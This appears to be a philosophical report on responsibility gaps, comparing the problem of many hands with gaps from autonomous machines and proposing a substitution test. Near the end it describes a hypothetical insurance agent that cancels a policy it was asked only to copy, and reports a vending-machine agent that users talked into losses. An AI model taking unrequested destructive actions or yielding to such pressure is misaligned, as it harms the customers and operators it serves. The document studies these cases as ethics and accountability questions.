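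Thompson also recommends describing outcomes more precisely. It may be impossible to find a person who caused an oil spill's environmental damage, but quite possible to find the people who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Braham and van Hees prove a related result in *Voids or Fragmentation*. They show that, for a large class of group decisions that no single person can dictate, the outcome can leave nobody responsible unless different people can be responsible for different features of it.

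These replies reduce the number of many-hands gaps without eliminating them. Thompson accepts that even after investigators have blamed everybody they can, the damage from a large spill or a financial crisis may far exceed what those individual failings seem to explain. In later work, he responds by giving named people the job of overseeing how an organisation is designed. In the bridge case, it is difficult even to find individuals to blame. Nobody forced the editors to act as they did, but their ignorance may have been reasonable, and no manager in the story ignored a warning.

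### What the group must be like

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors define the problem more strictly in a 2015 book. As quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they say it occurs when "the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome", but none of the individuals can. Under this definition, a gap exists only if the people involved form a group that can be responsible.

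A company with a board and a common purpose might qualify. The bridge editors are a harder case because they acted separately. The book allows for people who have no common aim but could reasonably be expected to form a group to prevent harm. Whether this includes the editors depends on details such as whether they knew of each other and could coordinate. If they could not have organised, the case does not meet the 2015 definition, even though the old man has just as much difficulty finding someone to blame.

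An earlier definition from van de Poel and several colleagues fits the case better. They described the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that may be morally problematic, depending partly on why people want to assign responsibility. If the purpose is to cover the old man's medical bills, a payment from the harbour authority may be enough. If the purpose is to stop the bridge from lifting too early again, somebody has to take on the job of checking the total wait.

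### Contributions that make no difference

When many people contribute to a harm, each may have three kinds of excuse. Each contribution may make little or no difference, knowledge may be so divided that nobody sees the danger, or roles may be so divided that nobody has the task of preventing the harm. All three are present in the bridge case, but they can occur separately, and some are better excuses than others.

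Suppose 1,000 households live beside a river and each decides whether to pour a can of old paint into it. Every hundredth can raises the level of poison enough to kill 100 fish. If all the households pour, they kill 1,000 fish.

One householder does not know how many of the other 999 will pour. Her can will matter only if that number ends in 99, because hers will then complete a hundred. If she thinks every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely, ten of the 1,000 possibilities end in 99, so her chance of killing 100 fish is 1 in 100. Her expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is 1/100 × 100 = 1 fish. She can truthfully say that her can will probably do nothing, but in expectation, pouring it is as bad as killing one fish for certain.

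In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) uses this reasoning to defend consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases do not change how many chickens farms raise. But a customer who does not know how many have been sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of a purchase is one more chicken. More generally, suppose *n* people act, each produces an equal share of a total good *g*, and one of them unknowingly triggers a total harm *B*. The expected value of each act is *g*/*n* − *B*/*n*, which is negative whenever *B* is greater than *g*.

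Kagan is concerned with the difference an act might make, and he rejects dividing the harm equally among the contributors. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. An equal division credits each with five lives. By that count, the fifth person, who isn't needed, should join in rather than save somebody else who will otherwise die.

The difference an act makes can be very unlike its expected harm. If 950 households pour their paint, 900 fish die, and no household could have saved a single fish by holding back, since 949 cans would also have killed 900. If all 1,000 pour, any one household could have saved 100 fish by holding back. Each household took the same risk in both cases, so it would be strange to blame all of them when the total is 1,000 and none of them when it is 950. It makes more sense to judge people by the risk they knowingly took. Himmelreich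 says much the same about the commander who sends out an unpredictable drone.

The old man's fall is like the river with 950 cans, because far more editors trimmed their pauses than the 601 needed to cause it. Suppose an editor had known about the danger and thought every possible number of other edits equally likely. She would have put her chance of making the decisive edit at 1 in 1,000, which is a serious risk to take to trim a pause by a hundredth of a second. But the editors did not know about the risk, so Kagan's reasoning cannot show that they were to blame.

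Kagan's calculation also does not apply when no contribution could be decisive. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. Each switch increases the current too little for the victim to feel, but together they cause terrible pain. If flipping one more switch never makes the pain worse, its expected harm is zero. Kagan accepts that such cases need a different argument.

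### When the expected harm disappears

In *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2018) objects that the calculation can fail even when there are thresholds. The calculation assumes that the effect of crossing a threshold roughly matches the number of contributions needed to reach it. For example, a poultry company that sells a million fewer chickens than expected might advertise more, find new customers abroad and cut production only slightly.

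The calculation also assumes that a contributor is as likely to be near a threshold as anywhere else. Nefsky relies here on an argument from Budolfson's (2018) *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. Large companies expect sales to vary and do not change production for every small deviation. Nefsky supposes that the American company Tyson, which produced about 40.9 million chickens a week in 2013, would cut production only when sales fell 5% short, or by about 8 million chickens. Sales usually stay close to what a company expects, so the chance that one customer's purchase is decisive is much smaller than 1 in 8 million.

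The same can happen on the river. Suppose the households pour about 450 cans every year, never fewer than 420 or more than 480. Together they kill 400 fish each year, and no single can makes a difference. A householder who knows these figures can correctly calculate that her expected harm is zero. Better information can also raise her expected harm. If she knew there was an even chance that exactly 499 others would pour, it would be at least 50 fish.

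Kagan's side can reasonably reply that a customer with less information has no reason to assume her purchase is harmless. If a drop of 8 million purchases would cause a company to raise fewer chickens, some purchase in that sequence must tip the decision, and she has no idea where hers comes. The dispute therefore depends partly on facts about the particular market and on what customers know about it. Nefsky shows that nobody can assume in advance that the expected harm of buying one chicken equals the harm of raising one.

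This affects whether there is a responsibility gap. When the householders' uncertainty is spread evenly, their expected harms add up to 1,000 fish, the number that die if everyone pours. Blame can't be added up as precisely, but the householders do at least enough wrong between them to account for the deaths. On the river with about 450 predictable cans, the expected harms add up to zero, yet 400 fish die every year. If these householders know that their own cans are harmless, it is hard to say what any of them does wrong to the fish.

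Perhaps pouring the paint shows contempt for the fish, whatever its effects. Nefsky considers a similar suggestion about eating meat and imagines Ben, who cares about animals but orders chicken because he has good reason to believe that his meal will not affect any. His order does not seem to express indifference to animals. It would if he ignored some other reason not to eat chicken, but then that reason would explain why he should not order it. Or perhaps the households have a duty as a group to stop. Kagan mentions such group duties but points out that it is unclear what they require of each member, especially if her own duties conflict with the group's.

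### Knowledge that nobody puts together

People can also have an excuse when the harm would not have happened without their contributions. Suppose a road crew puts a barrier across one lane of a tunnel for the night, as its permit allows. An electricity company switches off the tunnel's lights for repairs, as its own permit allows. Neither knows about the other's plans, and a motorcyclist hits the barrier in the dark. This is joint causation, because both acts were needed for the crash and neither was enough alone. Either team could have prevented the crash by waiting a day, but each lacked a piece of information that the other had.

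This leaves a gap only if nobody should have put the information together. If one office issued both permits, it should have compared them, and Thompson's reply to pleas of ignorance applies. Failures to share information are so common that a competent permit office would prepare for them. If two separate authorities issued the permits and had no reason to expect a conflict, the crash might be nobody's fault.

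When knowledge was divided among many people, an investigation can make them look less blameworthy than they were. The commission that examined the attacks of 11 September 2001 reported that "information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled". Thompson objects that these phrases do not mention anyone who failed to share or pool anything. The omission was deliberate. One of the commission's two leaders later explained that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Readers of such a report cannot tell whether nobody was to blame or the commission decided not to say who was.

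### A task that belongs to nobody

Suppose that the road crew and the electricity company know about each other's work. Each assumes that the other will put up warning lamps, and neither permit assigns the job. The division of roles is a poor excuse in this case, because both teams know about the danger and could remove it with a few lamps. Both are to blame if they do nothing. According to Wikisum, Thompson accepts the excuse "It's not my job" when an official's post is far removed from the events that led to the harm, but neither team in the tunnel is far removed from them.

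Divided roles do more to excuse people who do not know about a danger. If one of the bridge editors had been in charge of the total wait, her failure to add up the pauses would have been negligent. Nobody had that job, so each editor's ignorance is easier to excuse. An editor who noticed the problem but had no authority to restore other people's pauses would also be easier to excuse, provided she told somebody who had it.

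Thompson warns that trying to blame whoever organised the work badly often leads back to many hands, because an organisation's structure is usually the product of many decisions over many years. Some of the people who knew about its defects had no power to correct them, while those who had the power did not know, though he adds that they often should have. In the bridge example, we would ask who allowed a thousand people to change the program without requiring anyone to test the result. A manager who did so knowing the danger is to blame, but there may be no such person if the arrangement developed gradually as the work expanded.

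### Many hands in machine learning

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), describes the four levels where she had found it. First, companies and other institutions produce software without any one person making all the decisions. Second, separate groups of engineers within them write different parts and often borrow parts from elsewhere. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, the program runs on hardware, and after an accident it may be hard to tell whether the fault was in the code, the machine or the connection between them.

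Machine learning adds more stages. Cooper and colleagues describe a pipeline in which people decide what problem to solve, collect data, turn the problem into a task that a model can learn, choose a type of model, train many versions and pick the best. Others may then deploy and monitor the model. Different groups often handle different stages, and may repeat some many times. Harm can come from an early decision about what the model should predict or from a late technical choice, such as the random starting values for training.

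One of their examples is an imaginary program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Such a program could harm patients without anybody seeing the whole problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of the test photographs show light skin and that the program is right about 96% of these but only 56% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 56% = 94%. In a clinic where half the patients have dark skin, its accuracy would be 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 56% = 76%. The people who collected the photographs know that few show dark skin. The engineers know that they chose the version with the best average score, the sales staff know who the clinic's patients are, and the clinic knows only the 94% figure.

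As in the tunnel case, knowledge is divided among several people, but there is probably no real responsibility gap here. Uneven performance across patient groups is a familiar fault in medical software, and a competent engineer would test for it. The people involved would all be easier to excuse if the program had failed because of an unusual combination of small choices at every stage, each sensible and apparently harmless on its own.

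Cooper and colleagues regard the difficulty of tracing harms through the pipeline as a technical challenge that people can address. Good records would help identify the engineers in the skin-cancer case. But tracing can find a culprit only if there is one, as the log in the bridge case shows.

Developers also reuse models that other people have trained, and many people contributed to each of those models. Cooper and colleagues mention BERT, a language model that smaller companies could adapt for their own purposes. They point out that the creator of a general-purpose model may share the blame for a harmful use if it did not make clear what the model was suitable for.

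AI products now often have longer supply chains. One company may train a general model, a second may train it further on legal documents, a third may turn it into an agent that can read and send email, and a law firm may use the agent. The first company trains its model without knowing about the law firm's clients, and the firm does not know how that training was done. If each company tests only its own part, nobody tests how the agent handles confidential letters. This is a many-hands problem even if a test of the whole system would have made the agent's behaviour easy to predict.

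A supply chain can also concentrate responsibility. If a thousand products depend on one model and its developer carelessly leaves a serious flaw in it, that developer has made a large contribution to every resulting harm. Whether there is a responsibility gap therefore depends less on the number of companies in the chain than on what each one knew, what it could have changed and whether it had good reason to think another was checking.

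### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office scandal shows how easily people can conclude that nobody is to blame when the culprits are only hidden. In 1999 the Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, across its branches. Horizon was conventional software that did not learn. Its errors could make money seem to be missing from a branch, and the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran many of the branches, make up the losses. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

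Many people contributed to these convictions. Programmers made mistakes, support staff dealt with faults, investigators questioned subpostmasters, lawyers took them to court, and managers defended the system. Knowledge was also divided. Many subpostmasters have said the helpline told them nobody else was having such problems, and an individual programmer or helpline worker may have had little idea that an error in a branch's accounts could send somebody to prison.

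For the scandal as a whole, though, the gap was mostly one of evidence. In the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry chaired by Wyn Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still presented Horizon's data as reliable. In July 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence for its prosecutions without disclosing bugs he knew about. The people it had already prosecuted did not learn of this advice until 2020.

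People who knew about the errors and could have disclosed them had both knowledge and control, so they cannot use the bridge editors' excuse. It took years to establish who knew what, partly because so many people were involved and partly because the Post Office did not disclose what it had learned. Thompson might still find a partial gap, since the individual failings could seem too small compared with the hundreds of lives ruined. But some people would still be responsible, and the dispute would be about how much blame they deserve.

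## Telling the two gaps apart, and whether one is really the other

It is easy to see what excuses people in the van and bridge cases, because the van has a single engineer and anybody can work out by hand what the bridge program will do. Real AI accidents often involve both many contributors and a system that learns. We can't tell which of them leaves nobody to blame just from knowing that both are present.

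Published definitions provide the parts of a test for telling the two gaps apart. Königs counts something as a gap only if the machine's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible, so one question is what would change if the machine were less autonomous. Van de Poel and his co-authors find a many-hands problem where people can reasonably hold a collective responsible but none of its members, so a second question is what would change if the collective were one person. The test below, which is original to this report, combines these two questions.

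### A substitution test

The test starts from a harm for which nobody seems to be to blame and imagines two replacements, one at a time.

In the one-person swap, we replace everybody who contributed with one careful person who has all their knowledge and powers, and we leave the machine unchanged. If she would have prevented the harm, the gap closes, because anybody in her position who let it happen would be to blame. If she would not have prevented it, the gap remains even with only one person involved, so the number of people cannot be what excuses them, and the machine's autonomy is the likely cause.

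The machine swap replaces the original machine with a predictable one and leaves the people as they were, with their knowledge and powers divided among them. The new machine does the same damage, but by following fixed instructions that its makers and users can read. If any of them, taking as much care as their position requires, would have prevented the harm, the gap closes. If none of them would have, the gap remains, and the likely cause is that responsibility is dispersed among too many people.

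Each result is only "likely" because a gap that survives one swap may be a plain accident. Checking this requires the other swap.

The van already has only one person behind it, so the one-person swap leaves the gap in place. The machine swap closes it. If the van had followed a written instruction to steer left whenever it detected that pattern of reflections, a careful engineer would have read the instruction and removed it. The van's autonomy therefore caused the gap. For the bridge, the machine swap changes nothing, because the program was predictable from the start. The one-person swap closes the gap, because one person in charge of all thousand pauses would have known that she was halving the wait and would have checked whether a slow walker could still get off in time.

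Sometimes a gap depends on both the machine's unpredictability and the dispersal of human contributions, so removing either one closes it. Suppose three towns dose their swimming pools with the same free program, which learns how much chlorine to add and has no company supporting it. Each town tests it for a year and sees one overdose, which the local engineer reasonably blames on a faulty sensor. All three overdoses happen on the first hot day after a cold week, but each engineer knows about only one. The next summer, on another such day, the program adds too much chlorine and a swimmer's eyes are burned. One engineer with all three records would have seen the pattern and could have prevented the injury. Three separate engineers would also have prevented it if the program had come with readable instructions that said to double the dose on such days.

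In other cases neither swap is enough alone. Suppose the harbour authority gives its bridge a learning controller. A thousand people still look after one setting each, but the controller decides how long to wait, and nobody could predict the wait even from a complete list of the settings. Putting one person in charge of every setting would not close the gap, because that person could not predict the wait either. Bringing back the simple program would not close it either, because that would restore the original bridge case. The gap closes only with both swaps, when one person is in charge of a predictable program.

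| One careful person replaces all the contributors | A predictable machine replaces the original | Cause of the gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap stays | Gap closes | The machine's autonomy | The van |
| Gap closes | Gap stays | Dispersion among many people | The bridge |
| Gap closes | Gap closes | Autonomy and dispersion together, neither being enough alone | The swimming pools |
| Gap stays | Gap stays | If both swaps together close it, autonomy and dispersion were each enough alone; if they do not, the cause lies elsewhere | The bridge with a learning controller; a house that a storm destroys |

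The predictable machine in the test must be as liable to break down as any ordinary machine. Suppose an ordinary van crashes because its steering fails from a flaw that no inspection could reveal. A van that could never surprise anybody would not have crashed, so using it in the test would lead us to wrongly attribute the crash to autonomy.

### Where the test gives no clear answer

The result of the one-person swap depends on how clever the imagined person is. Someone of ordinary ability could easily add up a thousand pauses, but couldn't use everything known by the thousands of engineers who built a system. Someone of unlimited ability could use it all and might foresee almost anything the system did, in which case almost every autonomy gap would count as a many-hands gap. A reasonable compromise is to imagine someone with ordinary intelligence and as many working hours as the contributors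 had between them, but people could still disagree about what she would have noticed.

This weakness resembles the one Königs found in Himmelreich's definition, whose verdict depends on which human one imagines. The substitution test does at least avoid what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the "anthropomorphic mistake" of judging machines by the standard of an adult, because it replaces the machine only with another machine, and the people with a single person.

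The test is also hard to apply when the people are part of what makes the machine unpredictable. A language model learns from text by millions of writers. If one person had written all of it, the model would be different, so changing the number of contributors also changes the machine. The simplest solution is to merge only the people who built, sold and used the system, but this ignores the writers' contribution.

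Sparrow's autonomous weapon is another hard case for the machine swap. If he is right that the officer escapes responsibility because the weapon makes its own choices, even a predictable weapon could leave a gap, and the swap would not detect the cause. The test fits Matthias's version of the autonomy gap, which is about prediction, better than Sparrow's.

Finally, a swap may shrink a gap without closing it. If a single person who had done everything the contributors to a disaster did would deserve most but not all of the blame people want to assign, dispersion explains only part of the gap.

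### Whether the autonomy gap is really many hands

Some philosophers would deny that the test separates two distinct gaps. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap attributed to AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the problem of collective agency, depending on what kind of agent an AI system is.

Llorca Albareda (2024) outlines the argument in a conference abstract, *Uncovering the Gap*, starting from the control condition. The gap is supposed to arise because AI breaks the control an agent needs to be responsible. Other philosophers have replied that responsibility is a richer and more flexible concept than this assumes, that the gap is incoherent or unimportant, or that new concepts can fill it. Llorca Albareda sees merit in all these replies but thinks their weaknesses make it necessary to ask what sort of agency AI has.

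An AI system might be a moral agent that can bear responsibility, a moral agent that cannot, or not a moral agent at all. Llorca Albareda argues that in the first case people should understand it as a responsible collective agent, and that in the other two the gap reduces to the problem of many hands. The reasoning is presumably that if the machine cannot be responsible, the question goes back to the people behind it, and there are usually a lot of them.

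Llorca Albareda connects the belief in a special AI gap to "ethical proliferation", the tendency for each new technology to get its own ethics. On this view, other branches of applied ethics already have the same underlying problem. AI still brings new things for people to be responsible for, such as large and complex databases and the criteria used in training. It also has a greater impact than other technologies because there are so many systems in so many places.

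The idea that the gap from unpredictable machines is really the gap from dispersed human contributions is attractive because it fits many real cases. The automated car that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci used to illustrate a culpability gap involved at least eight parties, and the skin-cancer program went wrong because several groups each knew something different.

A lone engineer, like the one Königs imagined, is a difficulty for the view that the gap created by unpredictable machines is really a gap created by dispersed human contributions. Königs's engineer is negligent and therefore to blame, so her case contains no gap. But the engineer of the delivery van also worked alone, and took every care. If nobody is to blame for the pedestrian's broken leg, the reason cannot be that the blame is spread over too many people.

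Other people contributed to the accident, but their involvement doesn't explain why the engineer is excused. A defender of the reduction might object that no engineer really works alone. Others made her cameras and wrote some of her software, and a road authority decided which vehicles to allow. That is true of any van likely to exist. But even if she had known everything the camera makers and the authority knew, she would still have had no reason to expect trouble from wet tarmac.

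A better reply is that the pedestrian's injury is an accident and should not count as a gap. Anyone who says this must explain why the old man's fall is not also an accident, since no bridge editor was careless either. A good explanation is that the editors could have prevented the fall by combining what they knew, whereas no amount of cooperation would have prevented the pedestrian's injury. The definition by van de Poel and his co-authors reflects this difference, because it requires that people can reasonably hold the collective responsible.

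This position is coherent, and probably the best one for somebody who wants to keep many-hands gaps and reject autonomy gaps. However, it rejects the autonomy gap without reducing it to anything else. The engineer's excuse is still that nobody could have known what the van would do, which has nothing to do with how many people were involved. The dispute is over whether her case counts as a "gap", and on Königs's definition it still does.

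The gap also doesn't reduce to anything else if AI systems can bear responsibility. If the van itself were responsible for the swerve, there would be no gap to explain.

### Whether many hands is really a failure of prediction

Conversely, perhaps a many-hands gap is simply an autonomy gap in which the unpredictable thing is a group of people. A bridge editor does not know what the other 999 editors are doing, just as the engineer does not know what her van has learned.

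Veluwenkamp describes responsibility gaps as cases in which nobody is responsible for harm that an artificial agent caused, and counts both autonomous machines and collectives as artificial agents. In a joint paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a gap "technical" if the agent is a machine and "collective" if it is an organisation. These labels classify gaps by what kind of thing caused the harm, which may not be what excuses people. The old man's fall, for example, is a many-hands case even though the bridge program is a machine.

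Some rules also apply to both gaps. Königs expects some of his findings to carry over to many hands, and at least one does. A machine's autonomy doesn't excuse carelessness or malice, and neither does the number of people involved. An editor who had added up the pauses, seen the danger and trimmed hers anyway could not excuse herself by pointing to the other 999 editors.

Failures of prediction do explain some many-hands cases. In the tunnel, the road crew could not foresee that the electricity company would switch off the lights that night, and it would have waited if it had known. But the crew could have found out by phoning somebody who knew, whereas in the van case nobody had the information that the engineer lacked.

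The river is a clearer counterexample. When the households pour about 450 cans of paint into it every year, each householder can predict very well what the others will do, and she knows that her own can will not change how many fish die. Her excuse depends on a correct prediction. If people can foresee what their group will do and still nobody is to blame, the gap cannot be a failure to foresee it.

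Both cases involve a lack of control, but of different kinds, so appealing to control does little to defend this reduction. The engineer could not control her van when it swerved, though she could have kept it in the garage. The householder has complete control over her own can of paint and can predict what her neighbours will do, but she cannot control them. The concept of a control gap that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose is general enough to cover machines and organisations, but anyone who wanted to save the pedestrian or the fish would need to know which kind of control was missing.

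### Companies and machines as agents

A more promising way to connect the two gaps is to compare what causes the harm in each. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that companies and AI systems can both be agents without being individual humans. An agent, in his basic sense, represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of that representation. He argues that companies and states really are agents of this kind, since social scientists cannot explain their behaviour well without treating them as such. He suggests that a company is a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

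List thinks both companies and AI systems can leave responsibility gaps. Like Pettit, he counts the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster as a corporate example. An AI system might leave a gap if it caused harm even though its developers, owners, operators and regulators had all been diligent. He does not think unpredictability alone excuses the makers. In his view, people bear responsibility for what a company or an AI system does to the extent that they carried out the act, authorised it or designed the system behind it. These shares may not add up to the responsibility a person would bear for doing the same thing.

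To fill the rest of the gap, List considers holding the company or the machine itself responsible, but he warns against doing so merely because it would be convenient. A hurricane does not become responsible for the damage it causes just because nobody else is. To be responsible, an agent must be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have access to the information it needs to judge its options, and have control over which option it takes.

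A company can meet these conditions. It may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, and people can argue with it about what it ought to do. An organisation that can itself form aims, act and be held responsible is a group agent. Recognising group agents helps a great deal with many-hands gaps. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, gives the example of Britain's National Health Service, which gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. Many of the people involved may bear only a little responsibility, because their contributions were small, they were under pressure or they did not fully understand the situation. Storrs-Fox thinks only the group, here the British state, is fully culpable for the harm.

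This solution works only if the people form an organisation. List denies that a random collection of pedestrians, workers on strike, or villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need are group agents. The households on the river are even less organised than the villagers, so there is no agent to blame besides the householders. The bridge editors may be in the same position, although a harbour authority that employed them all might be a group agent.

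The philosopher David Copp considers responsibility gaps in which every member of an organisation has a good excuse, but it is hard to believe that nobody is to blame. He concludes that the organisation itself must be a moral agent, which can take the blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that an organisation might respond only to its own interests and never to moral reasons. No intuition about blame could make such an organisation a moral agent. They also ask why Copp's argument would not prove that machines are moral agents, and suggest that the only obstacle is that people find this less plausible to begin with. This is a serious problem for Copp, because his argument then relies on a judgement about organisations that it was supposed to support.

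List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet his conditions for responsibility, but he wrote in 2021 that there was still a big gap between pursuing goals and being a moral agent. Even a machine that was a moral agent would not always be responsible for the harm it caused. The delivery van could not interpret the reflections it met, so it lacked the information it needed. If it were a moral agent, it would have much the same excuse as its engineer. Sparrow's weapon, by contrast, knew that the soldiers were surrendering and bombed them anyway. It would have no such excuse, so moral agency would make a difference to whether it was responsible.

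The comparison between companies and machines also has an important limit. List notes that people make up a company, whereas they usually only cause an AI system to exist. A company cannot do anything unless some of its members act, but the van can drive while its engineer is asleep. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make a similar distinction between operators, who contribute directly to what an agent does, and enablers, such as designers and regulators, who make it possible. Organisations have both, but fully autonomous machines have only enablers. Someone investigating a company's wrongdoing can therefore expect to find people who were acting for it at the time, even if none of them did much wrong. Someone investigating an autonomous machine may find only decisions that people made long before the harm.

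A company's human members may also be what allows it to understand moral reasons. Storrs-Fox thinks Boeing can understand through its members that it acted wrongly, just as it builds planes through them. A machine has no human members, so it would need some moral understanding of its own.

List proposes that where AI systems cannot be moral agents, regulators should let them make high-stakes decisions only if legal representatives take on full responsibility for what the systems do. A reply to him, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues that such agreements can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only by relying on a group responsibility that is independently justified. That seems right about culpability, because an agreement that settles who pays cannot by itself make a blameless person blameworthy.

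### Kiener's argument that there is no gap

Kiener gives the same answer to both gaps. He argues that an abundance of people are answerable for the harm AI causes (his article's subtitle is *No Gap, but Abundance*).

His condition for strict answerability generalises from the case of the blameless lorry driver who ran over a child. The person must have caused the harm or contributed to it (the causation clause), and she must have had a duty to guard against harm of that type (the obligation clause).

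Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when somebody fails to act on it. Parents who had reason to take their children to the beach today, but didn't, now have reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener thinks that for the lorry driver, answering to the child's parents is at least part of the next best thing. This stretches Gardner's idea, because the driver, unlike the parents who missed the beach trip, did everything he had a duty to do. Kiener replies that there is still a mismatch between what the driver's precautions were meant to achieve and what happened. The most doubtful step in his argument is the claim that such a mismatch is enough to create a new duty, although most people would agree that the driver owes the family something.

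AI accidents usually involve more people than the lorry accident did, so Kiener has to show that the causation clause still works when causes combine. He imagines Carol, who leads the engineering of a self-driving vehicle's software, and Dan, who operates the vehicle. Neither is at fault. In one version, an anomaly in Carol's system and an unlucky combination of Dan's settings both make the vehicle accelerate, and either alone would have caused the crash, so the crash is overdetermined. Kiener holds that both are fully answerable, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are also responsible, and so Carol cannot excuse herself by pointing out that Dan also caused the crash.

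In another version, Dan's settings make the vehicle speed up, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have made it speed up if his settings had not. Only Dan is answerable, because Carol's system never took effect.

Kiener thinks the most common pattern in AI is joint causation, as in the tunnel crash. Carol's software speeds up a vehicle when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has bought the vehicle tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the vehicle speeds up, skids and crashes. Different software or different tyres would have prevented the crash. Kiener considers Carol and Dan both answerable for the whole crash, even though each only contributed to it. He extends this to the testers, regulators, designers and consultants behind a real vehicle, however small their contributions.

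The old man's fall fits neither overdetermination nor joint causation as Kiener defines them, because no single edit was sufficient or necessary for it. But Kiener can easily extend his clause to cover this case by adopting the broader test Porter and colleagues use, which counts every edit as a cause. And no edit was merely a backup, like Carol's, because all thousand shortened pauses were in effect when the bridge lifted.

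The obligation clause limits who is answerable. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general duty to guard against the risks normally associated with it, and that many have further duties because of their jobs. Quality engineers, for example, must test unusual situations, and users must stay within the prescribed limits. Someone whose holiday photographs ended up in the training data presumably has no such duty, and so owes nobody an answer.

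If the clauses are right, and the bridge editors had a duty to guard against accidents, neither case has a gap in answerability. But the cases still differ, because the abundance Kiener describes creates a dilemma for the bridge and not for the van, which has only one answerable person. A thousand people are answerable for the bridge, and it is impractical to hold them all answerable but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. Kiener's solution, in which somebody volunteers to take responsibility so that others can hold her answerable without injustice, is likewise needed only for the bridge.

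A thousand answers might also explain little to the old man. Each editor could truthfully say that she had trimmed a pause by a hundredth of a second for a sensible reason. None of these statements would explain how the wait fell from 20 seconds to 10, and it was nobody's job to know. Kiener could insist that each editor answers for the whole ten-second fall, not just her hundredth of a second, but she can give reasons only for her own edit.

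The gap in culpability remains in both cases. Kiener says that blame may still be appropriate if an inquiry uncovers fault, but the careful engineer and the bridge editors were not at fault. He also argues that people who have a fair and workable practice of answering to one another may not need to blame anyone who was not at fault, and he challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain what blame would add. It is hard to see what blame would add in the van case, but in the case of the surrendering soldiers, an honest account of the precautions taken might not satisfy families who believe that such a killing must have a wrongdoer.

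A person is either answerable or not, but she can be more or less to blame, so cases of many hands also raise the question of how much blame each contributor deserves. The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that people's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their causal contribution, and Kiener accepts a version of this. The answer then depends on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol and Dan contribute less when both are needed than when either would have been enough. If it means making a difference to whether it happens, they contribute more when both are needed, because either could then have prevented the crash. Kiener can leave this dispute unsettled, since at most it affects how strong somebody's duty to answer is and whom to ask first. But it has to be settled to know whether the individual shares of blame for a disaster add up to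 enough.

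## Cases in which both are at work: AI agents and organisations

A company that uses an AI agent may face both problems at once. Many of its employees shape what the agent does, and none of them can predict its behaviour in detail.

Suppose an insurance company uses an agent built on a language model to answer customers' letters. One team chooses the model, a second writes the agent's instructions, a third decides which records it can change, and a fourth tests it. A customer asks for a copy of her policy, and the agent cancels the policy instead.

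### How each problem makes the other worse

The agent's unpredictability makes it hard to say whose contribution mattered. For the bridge, investigators can work out what every edit did from a log and some arithmetic. The insurer's log is less useful because nobody can calculate how the agent would have acted if one employee had done her work differently, so investigators would have to run the agent many times. Suppose they suspect one sentence in the instructions, and the agent wrongly cancels policies in 2% of test runs with the sentence and 1.8% without it. Because chance affects the results, they would need about 37,000 runs of each version before a difference this small was twice its standard error. They would then know that the sentence raises the rate of wrong cancellations by about a tenth, but not whether the widow would have kept her policy without it.

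Dividing the work also makes the agent harder to predict. The employee who wrote the instructions may not know that another team has since allowed the agent to cancel policies, and the testers may have finished before that change. Someone who knew all this might have guessed that an ambiguous letter could lead the agent to cancel a policy. Constantinescu and Kaptein (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations*, argue that language models worsen the old problem of many hands in organisations, where people and AI systems interact at many levels.

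A small experiment shows how an agent's users add to the difficulty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Anthropic could not learn everything that strangers would try from its own staff, and each customer who talked the agent into a bargain added only a little to the loss.

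### Many machines are not many hands

A many-hands gap requires many people, so a group of AI agents is not enough to create one, even if the agents divide up a task, exchange messages and each do a small part of the damage, as a group of people might. If the standard view is right and AI agents are not moral agents, they cannot be blamed, and whether there is a many-hands gap depends on how many people are behind them.

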